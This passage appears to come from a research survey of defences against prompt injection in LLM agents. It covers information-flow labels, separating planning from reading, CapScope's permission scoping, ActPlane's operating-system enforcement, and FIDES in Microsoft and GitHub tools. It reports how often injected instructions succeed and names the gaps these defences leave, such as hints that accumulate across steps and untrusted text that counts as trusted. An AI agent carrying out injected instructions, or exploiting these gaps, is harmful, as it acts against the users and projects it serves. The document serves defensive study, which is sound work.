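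They measured the share of calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it, and compared it with the share in an ideal layout, where results go straight to the agent that needs them. Layouts that lacked some of these direct links fell further behind the ideal as tasks got longer. In tasks with 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, the share exceeded the ideal by about 5 percentage points when a coordinator relayed everything, 4 points in a hierarchy and 3 points in a ring.

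Linking all the agents directly matched the ideal layout, but someone then has to monitor more links. Five agents have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents also reduced the spread. Even the ideal layout left some calls under the sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that long tasks need a safe way to lower labels.

Their measure only approximates lost work, because a labelled call fails only if a policy forbids it. They leave tests on real workloads to future research. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests another remedy, graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. A policy using these labels would need a cutoff, and MemLineage's fading weights show how a label can drop below a cutoff and be lost after several rewrites.

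### Computer-use agents

Foerster and colleagues provide the main measurements of longer plans made without seeing the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 28% of its undefended performance with one plan and 57% with the best of five. These figures cover only the 109 automatically scored tasks that the undefended agent had completed within the 15-step cap. Published results for the same model are higher with 50 steps, at 58.1% of the benchmark instead of 37.7%. The comparison therefore leaves out tasks that the agent could finish only with more steps, and we can't tell from these results how much performance it would keep on them.

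The losses also varied by application. With the best of five plans, the isolated version completed 11 of the 12 tasks in the code editor VS Code but only 4 of the 13 in a spreadsheet program. The right steps in a spreadsheet may depend more on what is already in it, although these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

The separation reduced performance less for a weaker agent, which can gain almost as much from a stronger planner as it loses from the separation. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, completed 60 of 339 tasks without the defence. With a separate planner, it completed 51 using a single plan and 77 using the best of three plans.

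Foerster and colleagues left out the policies that check data before a call, so their completion rates show only the effect of separating planning from reading. COBRA, which enforces limits on web requests, completed about three-quarters as many computer tasks as an ordinary agent. There appears to be no published completion rate for label checks on mouse clicks and typing.

### Coding agents

A fixed plan works poorly for coding because the agent learns what to do next from error messages and failing tests. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents that work side by side. The Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act. The Safe Agent runs commands and edits files, and learns about untrusted text only through short hints. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint needs to contain only the information the Safe Agent still lacks for its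 next step.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and report that it kept task completion high and prevented prompt injection. The design offers no guarantee, because it relies on their observation that attacks on the strongest models need long texts. They therefore limit the length of each hint and run a detector on it. In a long task, the Safe Agent may receive a hint at every step, so the limit on each hint doesn't cap the total amount an attacker can convey.

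In the SWE-bench test, only the bug report counts as untrusted. The Safe Agent reads the project's files and the output of its commands directly. This avoids most of the build-up of untrusted text that a long coding task could cause, but it leaves the agent exposed if an attacker has written to the project.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, a system that treats the project's files as untrusted. A model predicts which permissions a task needs from the user's request and the names of the project's files, and the software fixes those permissions before the agent reads any file. Each sub-agent then receives only its own share of them. For example, the sub-agent that runs the tests cannot edit the source code, so if the test output contains a hidden instruction to change that code, the sub-agent cannot carry it out.

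They tested CapScope and three looser permission schemes on five small repair tasks in Python, with 75 attacked runs for each scheme:

| Scheme | Injected action carried out | Repair completed |
|---|---|---|
| The three looser schemes | 33 to 47 of 75 | 68 to 72 of 75 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

This greatly improves security with almost no loss of work, but the runs repeat the same five tasks. On a longer job, the model would have to predict many more permissions from file names alone, and a missing one could stop the work. Bouras and colleagues switched off the option to ask the user for an extra permission. CapScope also does not protect secrets, since an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy data between them.

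A check on tool calls can miss what a program does once it is running. If an agent wrote a script in one step and ran it in the next, the check would cover only the request to run the script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead enforces rules in the operating system, which can follow labels through every program that the agent starts. The paper compares ActPlane with FIDES and other systems on 190 short recordings of coding work. The rules, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history, came from real projects.

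| System | Honest recordings handled wrongly | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 24 of 76 | 73 of 114 |
| ActPlane | 18 of 76 | 28 of 114 |

A language model translated the rules for both systems, and bad translations caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrong blocks. The test shows that wrong blocks can be common even in short coding tasks, but it is not a fair measure of FIDES as a defence against prompt injection, which is what Costa and colleagues designed it for.

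Enforcement can also improve the agent's work. On 21 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, an agent with ActPlane scored 9.9 points higher on doing what the user asked than an agent without enforcement. This may be partly because ActPlane gives a reason for each refusal. In the 190 recordings, agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations when they received an explanation, and after 31.4% when they did not.

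Zheng and colleagues chose those 21 tasks from 217 because they contained rules that ActPlane could enforce. None of the 607 enforceable rules in their collection of project instructions needed a command for lowering labels. They explain that such commands are for long sessions, which their data did not include. They suggest starting a new process with no labels if labels build up.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

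Microsoft now includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Tool results without a label count as untrusted by default. When a call breaks a policy, the developer can have the software block it or ask the user. Long tasks are a problem, according to the documentation, because once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages and labels that weaken when the agent condenses its history.

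GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has an experimental version. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's server for agents labels content from public projects as untrusted and public, and content from private projects as trusted and private. Microsoft explains that an agent can then work without interruption while it stays within one kind of project. It needs approval to post publicly after reading content from both kinds.

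How long an agent can work depends largely on the labels GitHub chose. Reading files in a private project never makes the conversation untrusted, so the agent could read thousands of them. In a public project, reading a single file makes the conversation untrusted. But an instruction that someone copied into a private project from outside also counts as trusted.

Microsoft gives no figures for completed tasks, wrong blocks or approval requests in either product. No published test appears to have run a coding agent on tasks of 100 steps or more with label checks switched on. Agent Framework has a setting that passes labels along without blocking anything, so developers can see which calls the policy would have stopped. Rates measured from logs of real sessions in that mode could replace the assumed 10% and 2%.
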